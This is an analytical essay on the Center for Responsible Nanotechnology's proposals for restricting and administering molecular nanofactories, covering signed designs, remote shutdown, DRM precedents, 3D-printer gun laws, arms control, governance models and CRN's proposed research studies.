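The simplest restricted nanofactory would hold a short list of safe designs and have no way to load new ones. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and worried that an owner might open the machine and rewrite the list. They preferred a nanofactory that must get permission from a central controller every time somebody wants to make something.

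Suppose an engineer designs a hearing aid in a program that offers only certain parts. The engineer can build and test prototypes immediately, but nobody else can build the device until the design is approved. When the design is ready, software checks how much energy and power the device contains, whether it will hold together and how much computing it can do. Those checks might be enough for a toy made with a simple design kit, but a hearing aid would probably also go through a safety and effectiveness review like those for medical devices today.

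The central library then attaches conditions to the file. It might allow production only in certain countries, at a doctor's request and after the customer has paid the engineer's licence fee. The library signs the file by running it through a calculation that uses a secret number, the private key, and attaching the result. It then adds the file to a global catalogue. Every nanofactory would hold a matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. If anyone changed the design or its conditions after signing, the check would fail.

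When a customer orders the hearing aid, the nanofactory first verifies that it is connected to the real library. The controller checks the doctor's request, the payment and the location. The nanofactory then checks the signature, builds the hearing aid and reports back its status. Phoenix told Nanotechnology Now that a bulkier product would come out as a mostly solid brick and then unfold like a pop-up book.

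The connection would also help protect the machine. If someone tried to open it, the nanofactory could report the attempt immediately, and the founders expected the police to arrest the culprit. If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the controller could remotely disable every machine of that model. A physical cable would show where each nanofactory was, so the controller could apply local law. The founders also suggested that nanofactories and their products could contain tracking devices. In the strictest version, a nanofactory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself, so a thief could not take it away and study it at leisure.

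That last feature conflicts with the founders' promise of quick, cheap emergency aid. Earthquakes and floods often cut communications, which would ruin every nanofactory in the area just when people needed them. A household that lost its nanofactory could normally get a new one made by a neighbour, but after a regional failure no neighbour would have a working machine. The authority could allow machines a few days without a connection, but this would also give a thief a few days with a stolen machine before it was ruined.

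In a conflict, the off switch would be a target, because an enemy who cut the cables or took over the controller could shut down a country's civilian production without attacking the factories.

### Blocks of a billion atoms

Few designers would need to decide where each atom goes. Phoenix and Treder wanted designers to work with ready-made blocks at least 1,000 atoms on a side, or at least one billion atoms in total. In diamond, a block 1,000 atoms on a side would be about 180 nanometres wide, several times smaller than a bacterium. They argued that blocks this size would be too big to take part in biochemical reactions or to handle molecules as a fabricator does.

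The limit would restrict designers very little. Phoenix calculated in his 2003 design study that a slightly larger block, 200 nanometres wide, has room for about 8,000 parts, while a typical four-cylinder car engine has about 450. Since a typical human cell is about 100 times as wide as a block, most products would look and feel smooth.

However, a minimum size does not by itself make a block safe. According to the same study, a 200-nanometre block could also hold a complete assembler of the kind on which Phoenix based his fabricator. The contents matter more than the size, and Phoenix and Treder also required that no block contain machinery for building with molecules. With that condition, they were willing to let any responsible adult qualify to design more powerful products, because even a malicious engineer could not make the nanofactory produce an illicit fabricator.

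This assumes that safe blocks cannot add up to a dangerous machine, which is doubtful. A scanning probe microscope is far bigger than any block, but it can move single atoms because it has a very sharp tip and precise control. At ten atoms a second, one microscope would take more than four years to place the 1.4 billion atoms in a fabricator. But a nanofactory could make thousands of microscopes. If 8,000 of them each made one of the fabricator's 8,000 parts, they would place all the atoms in about five hours.

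The engineer would still need to know the right reactions and find a way to assemble the parts. Phoenix and Treder also wanted careful control of any product that could manipulate molecules, starting at the design stage. But a reviewer would have to recognise such a design, and probe microscopes are ordinary laboratory instruments with many legitimate buyers.

### Copying a locked machine

The central library could include the restricted nanofactory in its catalogue and let owners copy it without limit. Every copy would contain the same restrictions, so Phoenix and Treder reasoned that it would be as safe as the original. Fast copying, which made an arms race so alarming, would then become a cheap way to supply the world with nanofactories.

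The argument works only if the restrictions do, since copying would reproduce a flaw just as faithfully. It also demands extraordinary reliability. If a billion households each own a nanofactory for ten years, that makes 10^10 factory-years. Let p be the chance that someone breaks the restrictions on a given machine in a given year, and treat the machines as independent. The chance that nobody succeeds in ten years is about

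e^(−10^10 × p).

For this to be 90%, p has to be about 10^−11, or one in a hundred billion. Real machines would not be independent, because most owners would never try and a method that worked on one machine would probably work on millions. But security would still have to be nearly perfect, because anyone who made one unrestricted nanofactory could copy it and give the copies away. With enough power and feedstock, there could be thousands within a week. The controller could not disable them remotely, because whoever made them would have left out the remote control.

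Some of this risk would disappear if home nanofactories could not copy themselves. The Foresight Institute's undated essay *Limited, expensive nanofactories* predicts that they will not be able to, for economic reasons. Simple, specialised machines are cheaper and much faster than general ones at every stage of production, as Adam Smith observed of pin-making. The essay therefore predicts that billion-dollar plants will build the desktop machines, which would make "almost anything" except programmable equipment for molecular manufacturing.

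A machine that lacks the dangerous equipment is safer than one that has it behind a lock, and governments would have far fewer sites to guard if that equipment were kept in plants rather than homes. But this is a forecast of what most customers would buy, and it would not stop someone from paying more for a slower, general-purpose machine that could copy itself.

### One stolen fabricator

In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper mainly about accidents, in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In the abstract, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), they argued that a manufacturing system does not need to be able to move about, use natural resources or mutate. They concluded that a productive nanofactory does not require free-living replicators, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous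 replicator. They thought weapons were a more serious problem than grey goo because weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, and they placed the danger "in the context of military competition and arms control".

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from that competition. Treder had made a similar distinction the year before: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." The 2004 paper's design rules deal with runaway machines, while CRN proposed the restricted nanofactory to deal with misuse by people.

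A fabricator that cannot work on its own is still worth stealing. In announcing the paper, Foresight Institute compared a part removed from a nanofactory to a light bulb removed from its socket. The comparison is fair for accidents, but a light bulb works again in another socket. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to supply the power, instructions and feedstock that one fabricator needs. By Phoenix's estimate, it could then have a tabletop factory in about three months.

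This makes it hard to design a nanofactory that disables itself. Banks keep their most sensitive keys in sealed modules that erase them when someone opens the case, which makes the module useless to a thief. But erasing the keys in a nanofactory would leave the fabricators intact, and they are what the thief wants. The machine would have to wreck around 10^17 of them, perhaps after the thief had cut the power. If it missed one in a trillion, 100,000 would survive.

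### "Virtually unbreakable"

Phoenix and Treder nonetheless wrote that the control structure could apparently be made "virtually unbreakable". They based this claim on the cryptography in smart cards and digital mobile phones, which they expected companies to use soon in digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that stop customers from copying films, music and software. They cited a paper about DRM in support.

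They were right that the mathematics of signatures is very strong, since guessing the private key in a good scheme would take impossibly long. But attackers usually look for an error in how the system was built, and by 2003 there was already a famous example. In 1999 programmers released a small program that unlocked DVDs, after one company left a key poorly protected in its software player, one of many players the film industry had licensed.

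Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software that Sony had signed. Each signature should have used a fresh random number, but in 2010 hackers showed that Sony had used the same number repeatedly. Two signatures that share the number give two equations with two unknowns, one of which is the private key. Anyone who solved them could sign software as Sony. A similar mistake by the central library could let an attacker approve designs for every nanofactory in the world.

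Many people were also willing to try to get around such limits. Soghoian (2007), in *Caveat Venditor*, examined how customers hack products that manufacturers sell cheaply and try to lock to their business model.

CRN's nanofactory would be harder to attack than a DVD because it could report tampering and be shut down remotely. But DRM is worthwhile to a film company if it delays or discourages most copying, even if some piracy continues. Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make and distribute unrestricted nanofactories. Their threat of immediate arrest also would not deter a government that opens nanofactories in its own laboratories.

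### Stopping 3D printers from making guns

American states are now trying a much weaker version of the same idea. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a New York law, signed in May 2026, that would require 3D printers sold in the state to block the printing of gun parts. Software would compare each design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject anything similar. The requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if a panel of experts finds that the technology is not ready.

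California passed a similar law, AB 2047, in the autumn. Legislators had first planned deadlines in 2028 and 2029. According to Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, they amended the bill to wait for an industry standard from ASTM International. Neither state's requirement has taken effect, so there is no record yet of how well printers can enforce such a rule.

Critics expect the software to fail because it has to recognise a weapon by its shape. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) notes that weapon parts often have the same geometry as harmless parts, and gives the example of a hand drill that looks somewhat like a gun. Blocking the drill would block a useful tool, but allowing it would let gun designers imitate it. A supplier of shape-matching software told the Associated Press that the method is mature and ready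 to use, but Bill Decker, whose trade association supports both states' legislation, told the agency that "it's not going to work".

CRN's nanofactory would avoid part of this problem. A New York printer will make anything that does not resemble a listed design, whereas a restricted nanofactory would make only signed designs. Changing a weapon's shape would not fool the machine, but a designer could still try to fool the reviewers, who would face Stevenson's problem with far more complicated products. CRN's approach would also slow every harmless design that needed human review.

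CRN would also have an advantage in timing. It wanted the restrictions in place before the first nanofactory left the laboratory, so there would be no old, unrestricted models to collect. Existing 3D printers, by contrast, have no blocking software, and the trade association estimates that the number of printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million.

EFF, an American digital-rights group, says the California bill repeats the mistakes of DRM, and warns that it could lead to surveillance and tie customers to one supplier. Both warnings would apply more strongly to CRN's scheme, in which a central controller would know what every household made. EFF also argues that someone determined to make gun parts can build a printer from common components. Nobody could build a nanofactory that way today, but signatures and remote shutdown would not affect one that a rival project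 had built from scratch.

### Early release and the second project

Phoenix and Treder recognised this gap. They wrote that once one project had succeeded, a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous. They proposed making the first nanofactory widely available, so that few people would have a reason to start another. Someone who could already make cheap tools, computers and household goods would gain little from an expensive development programme. If the owners of the first nanofactory kept it to themselves, unmet demand would "virtually guarantee" an uncontrollable black market.

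The argument is reasonable for businesses and households. Most people who copied music illegally in 2003 wanted the music, and many later paid for it through legal services that were cheap and convenient. A company would also struggle to raise money for a rival nanofactory if the existing one was nearly free. Early release would work less well on anyone who wanted a product the authority refused to approve. It would probably not stop a rival project that was already close to success, because most of the money would already be spent.

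Early release would also make a second project easier. Rival engineers could study a working machine and use it to make better computers and instruments. Phoenix and Treder do not weigh this help against the loss of motive. The balance would probably differ between rivals, since a company with no market for its product would give up, while an army looking for weapons would use the help to continue its own project.

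Satellite navigation shows how a government might respond. The United States lets everyone use the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System for free. The European Union and China still spent billions on their own systems, partly because the American military could degrade or withhold the signal. A free nanofactory with a remote off switch would make other governments dependent in a similar way, but for most of what their citizens made. Even if the supply were generous, a government would want a say in who controlled the switch, or a second project to build a nanofactory without one.

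## Who would administer nanofactories

Phoenix had been thinking about who should control such a switch since before CRN existed. He concluded that no single kind of institution could do the job, because police would forbid too much, companies would neglect anyone who could not pay, and volunteer designers would publish things that ought to stay secret.

### Guardians, traders and sharers

Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival* describes two codes of conduct that suit different kinds of work. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix, 2002) explains both codes and adds a third.

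Armies, police forces and governments follow guardian ethics, because they protect things that an opponent could take. When a thief steals a car, the thief gains only what the owner loses, so the best a guardian can do is prevent the theft. Loyalty, obedience and tradition help with this, and sometimes so do force and deception. Companies follow commercial ethics, because both sides can gain from a trade, as when someone with spare wheat trades with someone who has spare eggs. They will trade more if they are honest and keep their contracts.

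Phoenix's addition, information ethics, suits anything that people can copy at almost no cost, such as programs, recipes and blueprints. Thousands of programmers wrote the Linux operating system without pay. They wanted as many people as possible to use it and asked only for credit.

The table combines Phoenix's comparison of the three systems in *Administering Nanotechnology*, an earlier post on the Foresight Institute's website, with weaknesses he described in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002).

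| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Safety | Profit | Freedom |
| Tolerance of risk | Very low | Moderate | Very high |
| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |
| Openness | Secretive | Partly open | Very open |
| Use of force | Common | Discouraged | Unthinkable |
| Typical weakness | Fears change and tries to control everything | Ignores hidden costs and people who can't pay | Treats secrets and private property as free |

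Jacobs warned that an organisation mixing these codes can become a "monstrous moral hybrid". In one of her examples, a police department tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and officers made many false arrests to collect it. Phoenix concluded that any problem that needs more than one code needs more than one organisation.

That is too strict. A university publishes research, sells patent licences and employs security guards, and it usually manages this by giving the jobs to different people under different rules. The police example supports the narrower point that it is dangerous to reward people for the wrong thing.

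Phoenix made a better argument for involving all three kinds of group by considering what would happen if one were missing. If nobody could use force against the worst abuses, companies' fear of lawsuits might keep products safe for a while, but eventually somebody would turn a design flaw into a weapon. If nobody could share designs freely, pirates would do it instead. If guardians restricted trade too heavily, a black market would form. Societies have often corrected such mistakes slowly. Phoenix's example was the Soviet Union, which ran its economy by guardian rules for decades before it collapsed. He thought nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such slow correction.

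### What each would want from an insulin pump

Suppose a company designs a wearable insulin pump that weighs 100 grams. The electricity to make one would cost less than $2, based on the energy figure in Phoenix's 2003 design study. The company spends $50 million on clinical trials and expects a million customers, so it has to charge each of them $50 just to recover that money.

The company wants the sole right to license the insulin pump's design, at a price that covers its costs. Phoenix accepted this, but pointed out that a company has no obligation to a patient who can't pay. Volunteer designers want to publish the file, let patients adapt it and charge nothing. Phoenix largely took their side. He wanted people to be able to give designs away, preferably with no tax or royalty, because any added cost would encourage illicit factories. A regulator wants proof that the pump is safe, and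 also worries that a machine that can inject insulin could inject poison. It would want to approve every modification, and if it discovered a security flaw, it would probably keep quiet until the flaw was fixed.

The trials cause the most obvious conflict. A free copy of the company's pump would save each patient about $50, but the company would then have no reason to pay for the next trial, and the volunteers don't have the $50 million to pay for it themselves. A government could pay for trials of free designs. This would fit Phoenix's list of guardian rules, which includes "Dispense largesse", but he did not propose it.

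Updates would cause another conflict, because volunteers might improve the pump's software every week while a review takes months. Phoenix thought the biggest problem might be getting such designers to accept regulation, since "Shun authority" is one of their rules and frustrated designers might obtain or build illicit factories. He pointed out that researchers who experiment on people already submit their plans to review boards, and he hoped the long training designers would need could also teach them responsibility.

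Something similar has since happened with insulin pumps. In the mid-2010s some diabetes patients wrote free software that adjusted their pumps automatically. It worked with certain old pumps because a security flaw let other devices send them commands. In 2019 the manufacturer, Medtronic, recalled pumps because of the flaw, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorised systems after one person received too much insulin. In 2023 the FDA cleared a version that the non-profit Tidepool had developed from the patients' software. The three kinds of group eventually worked together, as Phoenix hoped, but it took about eight years.

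### From three branches to one administration

Phoenix's earliest plan, which he had worked out with Robert Chappell, was for one organisation with three branches, called an "interlateral organization". In the Foresight Institute post, he suggested that each branch agree on its own policy and then negotiate with the others. Scientists and ethicists would advise all three but would not make the decisions. The organisation would inspect military programmes, certify products and designers, and settle disputes such as whether factories could make psychoactive drugs. It would need the support of all the major industrial nations and actual control over how people used the technology. It would aim to regulate just enough for reasonable safety, without driving anyone to the black market or to a separate development programme.

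By December 2002, Phoenix thought that even separate branches of one organisation would be difficult to maintain, and he took the Internet as his model. An American government agency had created it, and companies and hobbyists had then built on it without belonging to a common organisation. With nanofactories, guardians could regulate the network, companies could charge tolls, and volunteers could improve both the network and its products.

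Ten months later, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), CRN's founders again called for a single body. They said that no existing institution could manage all the benefits and risks, and that a new international one should be ready before the technology was. The two plans can fit together if the new body sets a few rules and leaves most of the work to others. But it would also have to stop anyone from building an unrestricted nanofactory, and no authority has that kind of power over the Internet.

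### One programme or several

CRN wanted the new administration to begin at the development stage. Phoenix wrote in *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning* that a single international programme might be safest, because independent programmes would multiply many of the risks, including that of somebody bypassing the technical restrictions.

If each programme has a chance q of letting an unrestricted nanofactory escape, and the programmes are independent, the chance that at least one of n programmes does so is

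1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 5%, the risk is 5% with one programme, about 23% with five and about 40% with ten.

A joint nanofactory programme might be less secure than a national one, because it would employ scientists from many countries, who could take what they learned home with them. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. When the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946, Britain used their experience to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. If a joint nanofactory programme broke up, it could leave several countries much closer to building a nanofactory than when it began.

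Phoenix expected governments to be reluctant. He thought a nation with an established programme would be less likely to join an international one, and leaders would be hard to persuade of the need for "giving up some control in order to retain some control". He therefore wanted preparations to begin early, but CRN was already late by its own forecasts. Treder said in October 2003 that building the administration might take as long as twenty years, which would have meant 2023. He later called the technology itself almost certain by 2020.

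### What the plan left open

CRN's plan for approving products was fairly detailed. Phoenix and Treder compared it to the work of the FDA and Underwriters Laboratories, a private American organisation that tests products for safety. The catalogue could apply each country's own rules, so a dispute over contraceptives, for example, would not have to be settled worldwide.

Local rules don't settle disputes over weapons, because a weapon that is legal in one country can threaten its neighbours. Phoenix and Treder wrote that national security would "demand limits" on weapons, but did not explain whether armies would have unrestricted nanofactories. If armies had them, the arms race could go ahead inside the system; otherwise, the administration would have to disarm the strongest states or persuade them to disarm. Phoenix hoped the plan might help with arms control "if nations could be restrained"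 from developing the technology separately, but restraining them was the hard part.

To prevent a monopoly, CRN relied on wide access to nanofactories, free designs and rivalry among the three kinds of group. But the administration would itself have a monopoly over what nanofactories could make. Phoenix cited a recent case of commercial interests influencing that sort of power, in which the United States had blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to supply poor countries with affordable medicines. He feared the same could happen to water filters and mosquito nets. WTO members did agree on an exception in August 2003, but its rules were so cumbersome that for many years the only shipments under it were of one HIV medicine, from Canada to Rwanda.

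Phoenix and Treder promised recommendations for the administration in "forthcoming papers". Treder (2006) was still describing how CRN would develop them, with groups of experts defining the problems and comparing their policies before CRN published recommendations. None of these papers gives the administration voting rules, a budget or any means of making a powerful state obey. KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) quotes CRN's view that the design would be "extremely difficult to accomplish" and that getting it implemented would be even harder.

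Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance*, recalled that most people had dismissed the idea in 2003 as unachievable, ill-advised or both. By 2008 he was "cautiously optimistic", partly because governments were taking more interest in the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other countries should act when a state fails to protect its own people. A cyclone had just struck Myanmar, and he wrote that a UN-approved invasion to deliver aid was under serious consideration. No invasion took place, and much of the aid arrived only after the country's neighbours had negotiated with its generals. The episode is poor evidence that states were ready to obey a global authority. Treder also conceded that an international administration might not prove necessary.

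### Gubrud's arms limits

Gubrud had started from the problem CRN left open, what to do about armies. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he acknowledged that people could easily dismiss a ban on using assemblers to make weapons as impossible to verify. But he thought the greatest danger was the quantity of weapons countries might produce, and that governments could verify a promise not to build such large arsenals or the facilities for making them. He called the method voluntary transparency, under which each country would let its treaty partners monitor agreed sites on its territory.

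Inspectors would need to monitor the factories' power supply as well as weapons. A country that left the treaty with 1,000 tabletop factories and doubled their number every twelve hours would have 16,000 after two days. By Phoenix's figures, the last doubling would need more than a gigawatt of electricity. If the treaty had limited the country's factories to 50 megawatts, it could build only about 600 a day and would need 25 days to reach 16,000. Limits on power could therefore give other governments several weeks to respond, provided that the country could not quickly connect its factories to ordinary power stations.

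Gubrud also wanted a treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons aimed at satellites, and early agreement on who owned the resources of the oceans and space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Since 2007, China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile.

Gubrud's longer-term answer was an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime", under which countries would keep their local laws but give up the right to defend themselves independently. Its reach would be similar to that of CRN's global administration. But Gubrud began with agreements between armed states, and his plan does little about criminals who smuggle nanofactories. CRN began with rules for a product, which do little about military use of legal nanofactories.

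He warned that agreements of this kind would last only while countries refrained from using force to settle disputes. Even a threat of force could make a government withdraw from a weak agreement during a crisis. Controls would be much easier to set up in peacetime, but the only natural supporters of arms control are members of the public who fear war, and the public is least afraid in peacetime.

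North Korea's example partly supports this warning. It announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, during a confrontation with the United States, and tested a bomb in 2006. But the United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the limits in their second strategic arms treaty until 1986, even though it never came into force and the early 1980s were among the tensest years of the Cold War. Building missiles took years, however, so neither side risked much by waiting to see what the other did. With nanofactories, a government that waited two weeks could fall too far behind to catch up, so it would have a strong reason to leave the agreement as soon as it suspected its partners of preparing to leave.

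### Cascio's case for openness

Cascio suggested to CRN's founders, when he interviewed them in 2006, that central control might also fail within countries that accepted it. He said copy protection keeps ordinary customers from lending a film to a friend or making a backup but does little to stop pirates who sell thousands of copies on the street. He expected controls on nanofactories to work the same way, driving the worst uses deep underground while preventing honest owners from making useful, mostly harmless things.

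Cascio preferred to make knowledge of the technology widely available so that professionals and amateurs could look for dangers together. He said most experts considered open-source software more secure than secret code. He also credited open access to the SARS virus genome with producing the treatment for the disease.

The SARS example is wrong, because doctors never had a proven treatment. Health workers stopped the 2003 outbreak mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, although the published genome helped laboratories develop tests. Covid-19 is a better example for Cascio. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and researchers designed a vaccine within days. But trials and production took most of the year, and by then the virus had spread around the world. Openness can greatly speed up the design of a defence, but testing and distributing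 it may still take too long.

The founders replied that it was too early to dismiss all top-down regulation, because a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm. They expected to need both central rules and bottom-up solutions. They accepted that regulation would mean losing many benefits, and that an open approach would seem to increase the danger from hobbyists and criminals compared with total control. But they did not think total control would work either. They told Cascio that even a worldwide dictatorship that kept the technology completely locked away "would not be safe", because its rulers might be "insanely stupid".

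They were most critical of a partly closed world, in which open-source design was a crime but bootleg nanofactories were available. Compared with that, openness would probably add little danger and would certainly improve defences. CRN's plan differs from the partly closed world because it would allow free designs. But if people broke the locks on even a few machines, it would start to resemble that world, because its restrictions would bind only honest owners.

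The founders added that even a thousand people or groups with unrestricted nanofactories would pose a substantial danger of disastrous abuse, and they were not certain that a million or a billion would be very much worse. How much worse depends on how likely each owner is to cause a disaster. If the chance is one in a million per year, a thousand owners produce a 0.1% yearly risk of at least one disaster. With a million owners the risk is 63%, and with a billion the world should expect about a thousand disasters a year. The founders' argument works only if the first thousand owners are already so dangerous that disaster is close to certain. That might be true of a thousand rival armies and criminal gangs, but probably not of a thousand well-guarded laboratories.

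### Freitas on bans and defences

Robert Freitas, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, thought existing methods could handle much of the regulation of nanofactories. His essay *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* (2006) responds to people who wanted to block research. He cites Joy and Sean Howard, who argued in the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* that the arms-control system needed to address weapons made with nanotechnology.

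Freitas argued that a ban would make the world more dangerous. Somebody would break it, and it would mostly slow down the responsible groups who would otherwise be developing defences, so the weapons would arrive first. The history of biological weapons offers some support for this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

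Freitas's own historical example is weaker. He quotes Reynolds's claim that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that, as a result, "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around". But the missiles came nearly seventy years after the law, from a huge German military programme, and Britain's restrictions on private inventors did not stop its government from matching that programme.

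Freitas proposed a legal ban on only the most dangerous machines, with lighter rules for safer ones. Governments already treat fireworks and explosives this way. Anyone can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use some stronger explosives, and treaties limit nuclear ones to a few nations. He would ban machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Other machines could be safe by design if, for example, they received all their instructions from outside and needed an ingredient that did not exist in nature. He wanted monitoring and defences already in place for accidents and crimes that still occurred, much as cities have fire extinguishers, sprinklers and fire brigades.

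This is a sensible way to deal with grey goo, the danger he discusses most, but it fits nanofactories less well. A criminal who steals an unrestricted nanofactory can copy it, which he couldn't do with a stolen case of explosives. Fire brigades are also a poor guide to defending against a rival army, which will study the defences and look for a way round them.

Freitas also suggested helping responsible groups to move quickly while slowing down "nations of concern". Those nations would probably see this as a bid for monopoly and hurry to catch up. For this reason, CRN opposed a monopoly by any nation or bloc and preferred a joint programme. Freitas's approach would still need some international authority, because he wanted both national and international sanctions against unsafe machines.

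### Who would restrain the administrators?

An authority that could find every secret nanofactory could also find every political opponent, and it could punish a rebellious city by turning off its factories. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, CRN's founders, Treder and Phoenix, listed "worldwide oppressive governance" as a possible global catastrophe from molecular manufacturing, alongside a fast arms race that leads to global war.

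Phoenix (2006), in *The Need For Limits*, went further and questioned the basis of CRN's plan. He wrote that the plan, like many others, assumes that some larger system such as the rule of law will keep the administrators in check. But if nanofactories are powerful enough, the people who control them can make their own law. Dictators have always needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Phoenix doubted that people's voices would still matter to those in power once factories needed almost no labour.

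He did not expect human goodness to solve this, because some people would cheat and others would copy them. He also did not trust rival leaders to restrain one another, because he thought their contest would be unstable and would end with one winner and massive oppression. He therefore thought the world needed a "most-powerful system" that could limit itself as well as everyone else.

Phoenix considered several candidates for this system and found problems with all of them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an automatic defence against dangerous machines. Others had suggested government by artificial intelligence without explaining how to build limits into it. Phoenix himself had once proposed government by people who had agreed to changes in their body chemistry to restrain some of their impulses. He had more hope for what Brin called "reciprocal accountability", in which citizens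 and officials can watch each other. This requires a public that pays attention and investigators who can trace harm back to whoever caused it, and Phoenix found recent trends in American media and democracy discouraging. He ended by suggesting that the biggest problem might be to create "a system of near-absolute power that will not become corrupt".

One partial answer would be to divide the power. Seven regional councils could each hold part of the key that signs designs, with any five needed for a signature. No small group could then secretly approve a weapon for itself, and the same rule could apply to turning off a region's factories. The Internet's address system already has a similar protection, a master key that can be used only when several people from different countries bring separate smart cards. But any three councils could block a medicine that the other four wanted. The arrangement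 would also fail if one council secretly built an unrestricted nanofactory, because that council would no longer need the others' signatures.

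## The thirty studies and eight scenarios

The founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) did not think they could design a safe administration by themselves, since so little was known about the machines it would control. In November 2007, CRN's home page, *Nanotechnology Research*, listed three aims, one of which was to "expedite a thorough examination" of what molecular manufacturing would do. Phoenix had already listed what to examine in *Thirty Essential Studies*. CRN could not afford to carry out most of the studies, so it needed to persuade others to do them.

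An abstract in *Nanotechnology*, an entry in MERLOT's catalogue of teaching materials, divides the studies into five groups. The table gives sample questions from each group, with provisional answers from CRN's papers and articles.

| Group | Sample questions | CRN's provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental theory | Can mechanically guided chemistry support a manufacturing industry? Do people underrate the idea because it is counterintuitive? | Apparently yes to both |
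| Technological capabilities | How well would systems based on diamond, proteins or DNA perform? | Nobody had studied most of the options, but a diamond-based factory might copy itself in less than a day |
| Bootstrapping | How much work would each route take, and how fast is the cost falling? | Perhaps surprisingly little work, and small groups could manage it within a few years of the first success |
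| Product capabilities | How strong, light and cheap would the products be? | Everyday products might be 100 to 1,000 times lighter |
| Policy | What would happen to arms races, policing and civil liberties? How could anyone limit the spread of nanofactories? | No single, simple rule would work |

The answers about effort and weight come from Phoenix's article on military uses in an issue of Nanotechnology Now by Rawstern, Phoenix and colleagues. He added that one or more secret programmes might already have begun, but gave no evidence.

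Some of the answers were too vague to be very useful. Phoenix's 2005 paper reported preliminary arguments that molecular machines might perform between 10^9 and 10^15 operations per error. About three in four of his nanofactory's largest blocks would contain a mistake at the lower figure, and about one in 700,000 at the higher. An engineer would need to know which figure was right before designing anything.

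### Why CRN wanted them all at once

Researchers would normally settle the chemistry first, then estimate what the products could do, then turn to policy. CRN thought there was no time for this. In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder (2005) wrote that the world had to understand the risks, make policy, and design and create institutions, which "could easily take twenty years", but he thought the technology could arrive in ten or fifteen. He was responding to calls for more research on the health and environmental risks of nanoparticles, and asked whether a tenth of government nanotechnology budgets would be enough. He thought it would cover only half of the important subjects, and that even the thirty studies "may take us halfway".

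CRN gave another reason in a March 2004 blog post, which Rawstern, Marlow and colleagues (2004) reprinted in *Nanotechnology & Security*. A measure that reduces one risk may increase another, so nobody can plan for each risk separately. CRN also warned that governments facing a sudden crisis would panic and adopt a patchwork of hasty rules.

Working in parallel is difficult because many policy answers depend on technical ones. A week's delay in an arms race would be disastrous if nanofactories copied themselves in twelve hours, but would hardly matter if copying took six weeks. Ordinary inspections might be enough in the slower case but would not work in the faster one. Phoenix argued in 2005 that people should begin estimating performance anyway, because the attempt would show which other questions needed study. That is good advice for engineers, but policy researchers would still have to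 prepare for several very different technologies, one of which might never exist.

Coefficient Giving wrote in *Atomically precise manufacturing*, a version of its 2015 review, that it was "highly uncertain" whether policy research would be effective before people agreed more about feasibility. Hindsight supports this doubt. A few million dollars of experiments on the basic reactions could have given governments a better idea of how urgent the other studies were.

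### What other people studied

Nobody seems to have carried out the thirty studies as a programme, but several projects covered parts of the list. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, had looked at molecular manufacturing before CRN existed. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) described its possible benefits, development risks and policy options, but said they did not intend to provide a definitive road map. This mostly supports Treder's complaint that there had been no adequate study.

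The closest match to the groups on theory and capabilities was the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which the Foresight Institute produced with Battelle, a company that manages American national laboratories. The subjects of its accompanying working papers (Foresight Institute, 2007) included building diamond with probe tips, engineering proteins and DNA, and the limits of self-assembly. The Nanofactory Collaboration later compiled a list of technical challenges as a long-term research strategy, in response to the National Research Council's request for experiments. Phoenix's own NASA-funded study dealt with bootstrapping.

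Altmann did the most thorough work on the military question. His *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (2005), a report to the German Foundation for Peace Research, appeared a year before his book.

The comparison of technical routes is still unfinished. In September 2023, sixteen years after the roadmap, people in the field had not agreed on what to build. Scientists and engineers met in San Francisco that month to discuss competing designs, including a molecular printer that would put molecular blocks in chosen positions. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) presents these designs as proposals.

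### Eleven essays

Treder wanted CRN's Task Force to define the problems before it recommended any policies. On 27 March 2006, the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published eleven of the members' essays. CRN listed them in its announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), and promised a second collection.

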